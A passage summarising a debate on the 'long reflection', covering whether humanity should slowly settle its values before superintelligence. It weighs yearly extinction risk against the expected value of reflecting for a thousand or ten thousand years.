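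Dai hopes for something similar, but thinks humanity cannot be secure until it has corrected most of its flaws, because it might otherwise lock in a mistake or end the process too soon. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Another commenter doubts that reflection leads to a single answer. People who read the same books in a different order may end up with different values, and the same would be true of a superintelligence. The commenter also considers holding future generations to the values of 2026, but notes that the same rule in past societies would have kept wives obedient to their husbands.

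By 2026, some people at Forethought believed superintelligence might make the reflection short. Torges replies that finishing it in months would mean letting AIs do nearly all the reflecting, and that the people who had to live with the results might find them alien.

Slow moral reflection is worthwhile only if the world is safe enough. At a yearly risk of 0.001%, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 years, so reflecting for that long is worthwhile if it raises the expected quality of the future from MacAskill's figure of 10% to a little over 11%. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, even a thousand-year reflection would have to raise the quality from 10% to 27%, and a 10,000-year reflection could never be worth the risk. If a superintelligence could reach equally good conclusions immediately, building it would be better than a 10,000-year reflection at the lower yearly risk only if the chance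 of catastrophe from building it were below about 10%.
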